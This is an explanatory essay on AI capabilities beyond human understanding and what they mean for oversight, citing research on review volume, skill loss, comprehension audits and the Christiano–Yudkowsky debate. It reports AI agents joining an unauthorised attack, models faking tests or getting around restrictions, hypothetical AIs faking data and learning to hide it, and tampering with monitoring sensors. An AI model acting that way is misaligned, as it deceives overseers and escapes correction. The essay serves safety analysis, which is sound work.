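# Superhuman AI capabilities that people cannot understand, and why they matter more later in AI development

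## What it means for a capability to be beyond human understanding

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does that task better than the best human experts. Chess programs reached that point in the late 1990s. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture in geometry. A superhuman system can still be easy to understand. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at long division, but people understand how it works. Superhuman ability becomes a problem when the people responsible for a system cannot tell why its answer is right, or whether it is right. They may then have no good way to check its work, improve it or notice that it is doing harm.

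Comprehension means being able to say why a result holds or a plan works, well enough to predict when it would fail. Verification means establishing that a result is correct. The two often go together, but people can verify a result without comprehending it. For example, a computer can check a suitably written proof that no person has read. Oversight is people's ability to judge what an AI system does and correct it. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system and whoever oversees it. A wide gap makes comprehension harder, though how much harder depends on the field and on what people need to understand.

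### Computation, reasoning and result

Someone who says they don't understand an AI system might mean its internal computation, the reasoning behind a result, or the result itself. In the OpenAI proof, the result fits in a sentence and number theorists can follow the reasoning, but nobody can explain in any detail how the model's internal computation produced that reasoning.

The computation is the hardest part to understand. A language model is a neural network, which turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer after layer, using billions of settings that were adjusted by a training process rather than written by a programmer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of the distinctions a model computes with may match no human concept. Researchers could locate such a pattern, measure when it is active, and change the model's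 behaviour by altering it, yet still be unable to say what it stands for. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and nobody has confirmed that such patterns exist. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a case in which researchers did work out what a network was computing. They trained a small network on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) and found that it had learned to convert addition into rotation about a circle. They could recognise this method because they already knew the relevant mathematics, Fourier analysis, which suggests that how opaque a computation is depends partly on what the people studying it know.

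People can see an AI system's result without understanding the reasoning behind it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) notes that even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain a chess engine's move, and that people trust the move because the engine wins. When the physicist Kyle Cranmer's team used machine learning to predict how densely dark matter clumps together, the software produced a formula that fit the data better than the human-made one. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Cranmer complained that the formula was "lacking the story about how you get there".

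Sometimes people cannot understand the result itself. Kaushik Sengupta's group designs wireless chips by specifying the performance they need and letting software work backwards to a layout. According to Princeton University (2025), the resulting designs defy intuition and outperform traditional chips. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told The Engineer. Engineers can still measure such a chip's output on a test bench, so they can verify that it works without understanding much of its design.

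### Four grades of difficulty

Capabilities can also be "beyond understanding" to very different degrees. In the mildest cases, any competent person could follow the work if there were less of it. Pierucci and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, could read the agents' written reasoning in some 1,300 transcripts, but the volume of text made it harder to work out what had happened.

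Some work is further from human understanding, but an expert could still follow it if somebody taught it. The OpenAI proof is an example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than *n*, to at most *n*<sup>1+o(1)</sup>, where the o(1) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. The best earlier construction used a square grid, which corresponds to one simple number system. The model instead used an endless sequence of ever larger number systems and projected points from them onto the plane. Nine mathematicians then worked through the argument. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shorter version that uses a single prime number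 where the model had used many, and they call the original "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. In their explicit example ε is about 6 × 10<sup>-38</sup>, which is tiny but enough to disprove the conjecture. They write that perhaps most experts had believed the conjecture. Experts could still follow the disproof once they had it, because it used a kind of mathematics they knew how to read.

Work that nobody would recognise as good in advance is harder still to understand. The physicist Rana Adhikari used design software to look for improvements to LIGO, the pair of observatories that detect gravitational waves by timing laser light along four-kilometre arms. The first designs were a mess, with no sense of symmetry. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that even after the team had cleaned them up, a student who proposed such a thing would have heard "No, no, that's ridiculous". But the design clearly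 worked, and the team spent months finding out why. The software had added a three-kilometre ring in which light circulates before leaving the instrument. This probably exploited a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier and no one had tried. If the builders had known of it, the detector would have been 10 to 15 per cent more sensitive from the start. After those months, an expert could teach the design. A piece of work can therefore move from one grade to another as people learn, so its grade reflects only what people understand at the time.

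The most extreme case would be work that no person could ever follow, however well it was explained. No one has produced a confirmed example. Pierucci and colleagues offer a thought experiment about the midpoint between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. People have no scale that runs from one to the other, but a model that stores both as lists of numbers has a midpoint between them. If the model's computation regularly used that midpoint, it would be a distinction with no human name. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a more general argument in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a person could not fully understand some other possible minds, because a human brain has finitely many states and those minds have vastly more. That seems right about full understanding, but comprehension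 requires much less. A technician can explain why a laptop crashed without holding all its possible states in mind. Whether anything is permanently beyond human understanding remains an open question. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (Wolpert, 2022) approaches it through the limits of human language.

### Cognitive uncontainability

Alignment researchers had terms for this before there were real cases to describe. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their heads and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a novice playing against it, but only within the game. The novice can easily contain it in the wider world, knowing that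 it will not reach out and knock over the table.

An agent is strongly uncontainable when it can use facts that people lack to build plans they would not recognise as likely to succeed. Yudkowsky's example is a medieval observer who wants to cool a house. The observer understands the problem and can suggest sensible solutions, such as building somewhere cooler or running river water over surfaces indoors. But if a visitor handed over exact plans for an air conditioner, the observer would see no reason to expect cold air from it. The machine works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, and because electricity can drive the motor that compresses it, and the observer knows neither fact. Greater intelligence or more time with the plans would not help much unless the observer rediscovered the physics. Seeing the machine run or having a lesson on pressure and temperature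 would help, but Yudkowsky stipulates that the observer gets neither.

Yudkowsky gives arguments for and against expecting AI systems to be to people what the 20th century is to the 10th. One argument in favour is that some domains are rich and only partly known. The standard example is human psychology, which is complicated and which people have already found surprising ways to exploit. Also, every earlier generation lacked facts that a later one used on its problems, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the laws that matter. On the other side, some domains look thoroughly known. Chemists understand chemical reactions well enough to be confident that no mind, however clever, could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The Fermi paradox, the puzzle that no aliens are in evidence, also counts against undiscovered physics such as faster-than-light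 travel, since someone would probably have used it to get here by now. Yudkowsky considers this only weak evidence. The chemistry argument is stronger, but it depends heavily on the restriction to non-radioactive reagents. Nuclear reactions can turn lead into gold, so a chemist who knew nothing of the nucleus would have been right that no ordinary reagent could do it but wrong to conclude that it was impossible.

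No system is therefore uncontainable in every domain. At tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yudkowsky adds the caveat that a machine playing tic-tac-toe is still in the real world, so it would have options outside the game if it could turn its circuits into a radio and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. A program can also be uncontainable while being less competent than people in general, because it can surprise them simply by searching where they find it hard to search. The software behind the LIGO design, which can only arrange optical parts, is a good example.

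### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can still predict some things about a system they cannot understand. If a spectator could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, would move next, the spectator could play at Deep Blue's level by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict exactly where a stronger one will move, but can predict with great confidence who will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state, in which an observer becomes less sure of a program's actions and more sure of their outcome as the program gets stronger. The term refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write a character much smarter than himself.

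A thought experiment shows that predicting a player's moves is separate from predicting the outcome of the game. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves on every turn, and a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using exactly those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the forecast of the game differs, because Deep Blue will probably win and RandomBlue will blunder. When Deep Blue plays an unexpected move, it has rated its chances higher after that move than after any alternative, so the most likely explanation is that the move has some merit the spectator missed. An unexpected move from RandomBlue tells the spectator only that the random selection produced a bad move.

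Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) gives a more everyday example, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. The visitor cannot predict any of the turns but has no doubt about the destination. One reader of the essay saw nothing mysterious in this, since people can also predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. To make such a forecast, though, the visitor must know that the friend wants to get to the airport, plans well and knows the roads. Deep Blue's programmers could be sure of its goal because they had built it in. If people are unsure of a system's goal, they can't take comfort in its competence, because a skilled driver would reach a different destination just as reliably.

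This means an overseer cannot approve a stronger system's actions by foreseeing them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that anyone, human or machine, who builds a more capable agent has to approve the design before knowing exactly what the agent will see, compute or do. Nor can an overseer list everything the system might try and block each item. An odd-looking step is also hard to classify on sight, because a brilliant move and a harmful one may both look like mistakes. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out Deep Blue's calculations and so predict every move, as a commenter on Arbital objected. But this would take an unfeasible amount of time, and the person would still not know what was good about each move.

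### Yampolskiy's claims and theorems about all programs

Yampolskiy (2019) goes further, arguing in *Unpredictability of AI* that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which actions a superintelligence will take, even when they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction. A person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence, which by definition is smarter than anyone. The companion paper on explanation adds that some decisions will have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, a lender's network might weigh a hundred facts about an applicant. A list of all hundred with their weights would be too complex for people to understand, while an explanation citing only the top two would misstate how the system decided.

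The proof applies only to predicting everything a superintelligence does, since a person could predict its every move at tic-tac-toe without being as intelligent. Yampolskiy concedes that statistical forecasts can beat chance, that people can often predict outcomes without predicting the steps, and that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, are foreseeable because they are useful for almost any purpose. Explanations between people are never completely accurate either, but people still find them useful. The conclusion that "100% safe AI" is impossible but safer AI is possible would also be true of bridges, and is easier to accept than the word "unpredictability" suggests.

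Yampolskiy also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that if some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes from this that no verifier can certify that a general AI system behaves safely on every possible input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain the idea informally in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. If someone had a perfect checker, an adversary could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the verdict.

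The theorem concerns arbitrary programs. It rules out a checker that works on every program anyone could write, including programs designed to defeat it. It leaves open whether people can establish that one particular program is safe, and engineers do prove things about particular programs. Melo and colleagues suggest building systems out of parts with known guarantees. One simple design passes every output through a judge and substitutes a harmless default whenever the judge objects. For a fixed network that reads *L* bits of input, one could even test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, although at 300 bits there are already more inputs than atoms in the observable universe. They acknowledge that somebody would still have to write a judge that can tell good outputs from bad. The theorem therefore has little bearing on any actual model, where the obstacle is the practical difficulty of judging the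 outputs.

### What oversight is for, and how ratings train a model

People want to judge an AI system's work partly to decide whether to act on it. Park lists the questions someone must be able to ask when a system recommends something with serious consequences: what it optimised, what evidence it left out, which failures remain plausible, and whether it answered the question it was given. *Self++* (2026), a proposal for human-AI interfaces, warns that when machine reasoning exceeds what people can follow, they risk losing the ability to understand proposals, contest them and rely on them to the right degree. An engineer who cannot answer Park's questions can still follow the system's recommendation, but cannot tell when to stop following it.

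Judgements of this kind also shape the system itself. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but not always helpfully. Developers then show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. There are usually far too few human ratings to cover everything, so developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the first model over many rounds to give answers that the second scores highly. Some training uses automatic tests instead of opinions, such as checking whether a piece of code runs. Where no such test exists, the training process relies on the ratings to determine which answers are good.

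A rating measures how good an answer looked to the rater. For a recipe or a short letter, that is usually close to how good the answer was. But Adhikari has said he would have rejected the better gravitational-wave detector on sight, and training a model on that rejection would have made it less likely to propose the design again.

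## Overseeing AI work that people could still understand

Raters are less likely to be fooled by work they could have done themselves, and much of what AI systems produce is still work of this kind. A competent programmer can usually read a file of AI-written code and tell what it does and whether it does what was asked. Researchers disagree about how long this will remain true, but while it does, the main difficulty for overseers is finding the time to review the work.

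The failures look ordinary too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) lists several that researchers have already documented. A model leaves part of a program unwritten, fakes a test that was failing, does something destructive, or gets around a restriction on the system it is working in. Other failures are accidents, where the model misreads its instructions or the person giving them leaves out necessary information. A faked test might be three lines of code that report success without running anything, and anyone who can program will see the problem by reading them.

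### Finding faults and training them away

In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, imagines companies training language models on transcripts of successful customer-service conversations and improving them using customers' satisfaction ratings. The models give out false information about products, explain how to do dangerous or illegal things, and insult people. So the companies set up conversations likely to provoke these faults, penalise the bad answers and reinforce better ones. If they penalise too heavily, the models start refusing good questions. With enough of this training, the problems become much rarer, and some observers conclude that the market has solved the safety problem, since unsafe products don't sell.

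Karnofsky is less reassured, because companies can only penalise what somebody notices. A customer who receives a polite, confident and wrong answer about a warranty may well give it five stars. Later in the story, AI systems do research, and some write up new algorithms using faked data. Engineers use one of these algorithms for a while before something odd leads them to investigate, and they find that it improves nothing. The engineers then train the systems not to fake data. This might teach a system to stop, or to fake data only where nobody is likely to check, and reported incidents would fall in both cases. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who hid his drug use so well that he seemed unusually clean.

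Karnofsky's story is hypothetical, and he uses it to illustrate the risk rather than to argue that models will learn concealment. It shows that finding fewer faults is weak evidence that fewer exist when the developer has been penalizing the model for the faults people find. While experts can still understand the work, they can estimate the fault rate fairly well by picking finished pieces at random, including ones nobody has complained about, and checking them from scratch, for example by rerunning the experiment behind a reported result. This estimate doesn't depend on which faults happened to surface. But the checking takes many hours of expert time, and the amount of work to check has been growing very quickly.

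### How much of the work AI now does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) put the share at 90 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues cite figures of 80 per cent for OpenAI and 75 per cent for new code at Google. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines without measuring their quality, but the number of lines is what matters for a reviewer.

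AI's share of research is smaller and harder to define. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise, correct and approve the output without understanding it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and they had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

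The companies made these measurements themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. But the trend is large enough that errors in the percentages hardly affect the argument about review.

### When there is more than people can read

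Oversight can fail through volume alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team has five reviewers, and each can read 2,000 lines of code a day carefully enough to catch any fault, so together they can read 10,000. If the team and its AI systems produce *P* lines a day, and *P* is at least 10,000, the share nobody reads is 1 − 10,000/*P*. Suppose also that there is one serious fault in every 10,000 lines.

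| Lines produced per day (invented) | Share left unread | Serious faults per day | Faults in unread code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 75% | 4 | 3 |
| 80,000 | 87.5% | 8 | 7 |
| 160,000 | 93.75% | 16 | 15 |

The lines in the last row are as easy to understand as those in the first. But even if better AI halved the fault rate each time output doubled, the team would still produce one serious fault a day, and at 80,000 lines there would be a seven in eight chance that nobody read it. To keep up at that point, the team would need forty reviewers instead of five. If the five read eight times as fast instead, they would probably miss more faults, even though every line would be recorded as reviewed.

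Real teams can do better than this by concentrating on the riskiest code and letting automatic tests catch some of the rest. Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change before it goes in, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. But the company wrote that human review would become the bottleneck if people could not keep up with Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review had already become the bottleneck by June 2026.

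Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI work is likely to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand, and they cite statements from laboratory staff as support. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that colleagues were losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models, and added that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first had written. Roon thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are a few people's impressions, selected to support an argument, but they come from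 inside the companies, where outsiders can't measure how much of the work people still read.

### Review comments in open-source projects

Outsiders can measure what happens in open-source projects because the code and the discussion of it are public. Bodkin and colleagues examined pull requests in 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. A pull request is a proposed change that other people can read and comment on before someone merges it into the project. The researchers compared October 2025 to June 2026 with the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were in wide use. They identified AI-written changes by traces such as signatures left by coding tools, accounts belonging to AI agents, and the standard names some tools give their work. By the second quarter of 2026, they could detect AI in 17 per cent of pull requests. The true share must be higher,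 since many tools leave no trace.

Human reviewers looked at roughly 80 per cent of the changes with no detected AI use, about the same as in 2024. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors. Reviewers wrote far less, however. In early 2024 they left 3.96 comments per thousand lines on the changes they reviewed. By June 2026 they left 1.82 on changes without detected AI use and 1.44 on changes with it. People reviewed the smallest share of changes from 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. The share reviewed for such accounts fell from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026. Among projects active throughout the study, the June figure was 44 per cent, so much of the drop came from a shift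 in which projects the study covered.

The study's monthly totals suggest that comments per line fell partly because reviewers wrote less, but mostly because they faced more lines. For reviewed changes without detected AI use, the average length grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while the average number of comments per change fell from about 1.5 to 1.1. This closely resembles the team in the invented example that reviews everything but reads faster. It doesn't prove that reviewers read faster, because a reviewer can read carefully without commenting, and better code should attract fewer comments. The line counts also include machine-generated files that nobody would normally read. The decline in comments per line was nearly as steep where the researchers detected no AI use, so they cannot show that AI caused it, although some of those changes surely involved AI too.

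### Whether reviewers keep their skills

The invented example assumed that reviewers stay equally good at their job, but they may not if they rely on AI while learning it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, in experiments backed by Anthropic. For the main experiment, they recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned 26 to work with a chat assistant that could write complete solutions on request, and the other 26 to work without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks using Trio, then took a 27-point quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

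The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, which the paper gives as a 17 per cent difference. The gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and one this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred if the assistant made no difference. People with the assistant did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. This is worrying because reviewers mostly look for what is wrong with code.

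Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted users into six patterns of use. Four people had the assistant write everything, and they averaged 39 per cent. Another four kept asking it to find and fix their bugs; they were the slowest and averaged 24 per cent. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. The groups are tiny and the participants chose their own approach, so the differences may simply reflect stronger programmers asking better questions.

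Other trials had mixed results that fit this pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. By contrast, in a set of trials with 1,222 participants in total, people did worse without help after having had it, mainly those who had asked for solutions instead of hints. None of this shows whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin measured a failure to learn a new skill during about half an hour with a chat assistant. They expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which people can use without stopping to write a question, and the laboratories have been moving towards agents.

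### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly and stopping work when they fail. In a comprehension audit, independent experts with access to a company's internal systems follow its research as it happens. They select contributions, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team producing three times as much code with fewer review comments per line. The auditors study each contribution without telling the people responsible, then call them to a meeting at short notice so they have little time to prepare.

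The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last ninety minutes. Contributors explain what they built, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They can use AI tools to find and display their work but not to analyse it or compose answers. For each important aspect of the work, at least one person present must be able to answer questions. The auditors also look for signs that someone understood that aspect when the team approved the work.

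Contributors need to deeply understand the design, how the code behaves and the process they followed. They should also know the findings and the analysis behind them well. They need to know only as much about the trained model's internals as researchers in the field do, which is often not much.

In one of the paper's fictional examples, a system tries many training set-ups and automatically passes the best model to other teams. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the ranking leaves out any run that stops early. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague finds that the code instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore have ranked first, and nobody present knows whether one ever did. The team fails the audit, even though someone had reviewed every pull request. In a second example, an engineer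 admits under questioning that they cannot justify having discarded an odd test result. That team passes with recommendations, because the engineer understands the mistake and the audit tests understanding rather than scientific judgement.

After a failure, the company must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem. If the gaps are smaller, the team passes on the condition that it closes them by a deadline. A unit that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. The company does not discipline individuals, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

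Random audits are good at detecting a general decline. If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that 17 random audits find no failure is 0.75<sup>17</sup>, or less than 1 per cent. If only one in twenty would fail, auditors need 90 audits for the same confidence. Auditors could easily miss a single dangerous contribution in an otherwise careful laboratory unless a warning sign led them to it.

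No company has tried the scheme. The paper estimates that a pilot of 22 audits would take auditors about 1,000 hours, or some 45 per audit, and the auditors would need the same scarce expertise as the people they examine. If the pilot found no gaps in the staff's understanding, there might be none or the audits might have missed them, and the paper accepts that the pilot couldn't show which. Auditors who depend on a few laboratories for income or access would have reasons to be lenient, and a company behind its competitors would have reasons to weaken the rules. The paper therefore favours making audits by accredited outsiders compulsory.

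Every team would fail without the lenient third tier, but it also means a team could pass every audit and still know very little about what its model had learned.

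## Why incomprehensible capabilities are expected to matter more later

Many alignment researchers expect that, given enough time, somebody could explain the work of the first AI systems that transform research, and that only later, stronger systems will produce work that nobody can explain. If they are right, people will first struggle to oversee AI because there is too much understandable work to read. That would give them some time, and the help of those first systems, to prepare for the later work. Researchers disagree about how much time there would be and whether it would help.

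### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). The Eliezer of the title is Yudkowsky, who had just published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Christiano's argument runs through several of his numbered replies to that list. Put together, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems have advantages over people that don't depend on understanding more. They are fast and cheap, and a developer can run as many copies as its computers will hold.
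2. These advantages are large enough for AI to transform research while it still understands much of the world no better than people do.
3. Less impressive systems come before more impressive ones.
4. So for a while AI will do a great deal of important work that people could follow.
5. Problems that matter in the long run, such as plans resting on facts that people lack, may not arise during that time. Anyone who thinks they will needs a separate argument.

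As a hypothetical example, if a model were exactly as good as a decent engineer and worked no faster, a thousand copies running around the clock would put in 168,000 hours a week. One engineer working forty hours a week would need about 80 years to put in that many, though another engineer could still read any page of the copies' work.

Christiano had already defended the claim that less impressive systems come first. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. He concluded that somebody will build a slightly worse version of general AI first, and that even this would radically change the world. In 2022 he added that training keeps favouring systems that do impressive-looking things, so a system that hid its abilities would lose out to one that showed them. He also expects AI to improve AI by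 doing research much as people do, and to get better at it gradually rather than by crossing a threshold.

Christiano is more tentative about what AI systems will understand. He thinks it is plausible that they will learn much of how to think by predicting what people write, and that even a mind quite unlike a human one would build up its science through experiments and reasoning that a scientist would recognise. He thinks Yudkowsky was far too confident that AI would be very alien and know many things people don't.

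The original version of the argument also made the stronger claim that AI would "obsolete human contributions to alignment" well before it needed superhuman understanding of much of the world. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that this was a very high bar if taken literally. Christiano agreed that the claim was incorrect and struck it out. He still thought such systems might contribute a lot compared with people, but expected people to have something to add because their strengths would differ. Withdrawing the claim weakens the hope that AI systems could finish the alignment work while people could still follow it. AI may become able to do all of that work only after its work has become hard to follow, so people would have to do part of it themselves.

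The warning about long-run considerations came up in a dispute over whether AI systems would cooperate by reasoning about one another's code. Christiano expected early systems to be so messy that even another AI would have to judge them by their behaviour, as people do. He complained that Yudkowsky tends to identify something important about the long run and then assert without evidence that it also applies in the short term.

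Yudkowsky replies that the claim about less impressive systems may be true and still not matter. In a 2021 dialogue with Christiano, he said that such statements are very often "true, but not the way the person visualized them". He argued that a slightly worse AI might come first but change little if it was not the one whose exciting results led a board to spend $100 million on a bigger version. Events have favoured Christiano on this point. The models of 2025 and 2026 were less impressive than whatever comes next, and the laboratories were using them for most of their code.

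### Why the problem grows with capability

Christiano does not expect this early phase to last. He thinks AI will ultimately be "wildly superhuman" and that there is no strong technical barrier near the human level. His reply to Yudkowsky lists difficulties that get worse as systems improve.

One reason is that people can check a smaller share of AI systems' work as the systems get stronger. An engineer can run a piece of code or repeat an experiment, but a stronger system can act on facts the engineer has never heard of. Christiano gives the example of a system that tampers with the sensors people use to monitor it, by a method they would not recognise even after studying its proposed actions for a very long time. This could become a problem even with a system that was trying to help, because training can produce opaque models of the world directly, and that may be much more efficient than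 having AI do science the way humans do. AI systems might then unavoidably know things that people don't, and the recognisable science Christiano hoped for would be displaced by a faster method. He also notes that most known methods for training AI to answer questions beyond people's reach seem to work only for questions people could answer with a lot more computing power.

The stakes also rise as systems improve, because people give better systems more important work. A model that writes a faulty test can waste an afternoon. At the other extreme, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm, people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of the future.

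Mistakes also become harder to reverse. A team can restore yesterday's version of its code, but some bad actions have no recognisable consequences for many years. Christiano suggests that by the time the harm became visible, the world might be too complicated for anyone to judge whether things had gone well or badly. People would then have no complaint to investigate and no obvious earlier state to restore.

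Good behaviour also has to carry over from work people can check to work they can't. The AIs doing research in Karnofsky's story, penalised for faking data, might have learned to be honest or only to avoid getting caught. The difference is hard to see while every experiment is easy to repeat, but it matters once the work becomes too expensive or too obscure to repeat. Christiano doubts that good behaviour has to carry over in one huge leap, since developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. He is most optimistic about methods in which the judge that scores the system gets smarter along with it. This would replace one large step with many small ones, but each would still need a judge good enough to score the system at that stage.

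These difficulties make each other worse, because nobody can reverse an error that nobody has detected. They are also easy to postpone. Christiano expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience may not force them to solve it until it is too late. A laboratory could get through the early phase by fixing ordinary faults and learn very little about the faults that appear later.

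### The narrow human range

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, because human ability covers only a small part of the possible range. Within about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. One of them, AlphaGo Zero, started from scratch, used no human games, and became vastly stronger than any person in three days.

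There are physical reasons to expect AI to surpass human intelligence. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. General intelligence has had little time to evolve, and the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. A company can sometimes get ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. Yudkowsky adds that an AI not far above the human level, or even below it, might begin to improve itself all the way to superintelligence. His example is the twentieth-century mathematician John von Neumann, if he could think very fast, read his own source code and try out altered copies of himself.

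In the discussion under MIRI's document, a reader asked for evidence for its claim that AI vastly outstrips people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A defender of the document conceded that this was hyperbole and gave rough timelines. Chess programs were comparable to people in the mid-1960s and took about forty years to become seriously superhuman. Go took about eight years from the first programs that could play reasonably, and recognising a dog in a photograph took about five. Even if the range of human ability is narrow, AI can take decades to cross it when progress is slow.

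The same defender argued that the change looks sudden to anyone with a particular job to fill. If a company needs to sort photographs with an error rate below 10 per cent, a program is useless until it reaches that standard. From then on it is better than a person because it is faster, cheaper and never tires. This is a fair description of automation, but it supports Christiano as much as MIRI, because the program's sudden advantage comes from its speed and cost, and people can still check its answers by looking at the photographs.

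The human range also measures how well a system performs, not how well people can understand its work. Mathematicians could read the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, even though none of them had managed to find one. Systems might therefore pass through the human range quickly and, for some time afterwards, still produce work that experts could follow. Anyone who expects people to stop understanding the work soon after that point has to believe that AI systems outperform people mainly by using facts or concepts that people lack. Yudkowsky believes this and describes the thinking inside current models as utterly alien. Christiano thinks AI systems may instead have a profile of knowledge similar to people's, only slightly better.

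Yudkowsky has a further objection that would apply even if progress were slow. He thinks the world will be safe only if somebody uses AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and that any AI able to do this must work out things people don't know. If people could fully understand all the effects of its plan in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than people in that field, and so too weak to help enough. On this view, AI may well do years of work that people can understand, but the work needed to make the world safe will not be comprehensible.

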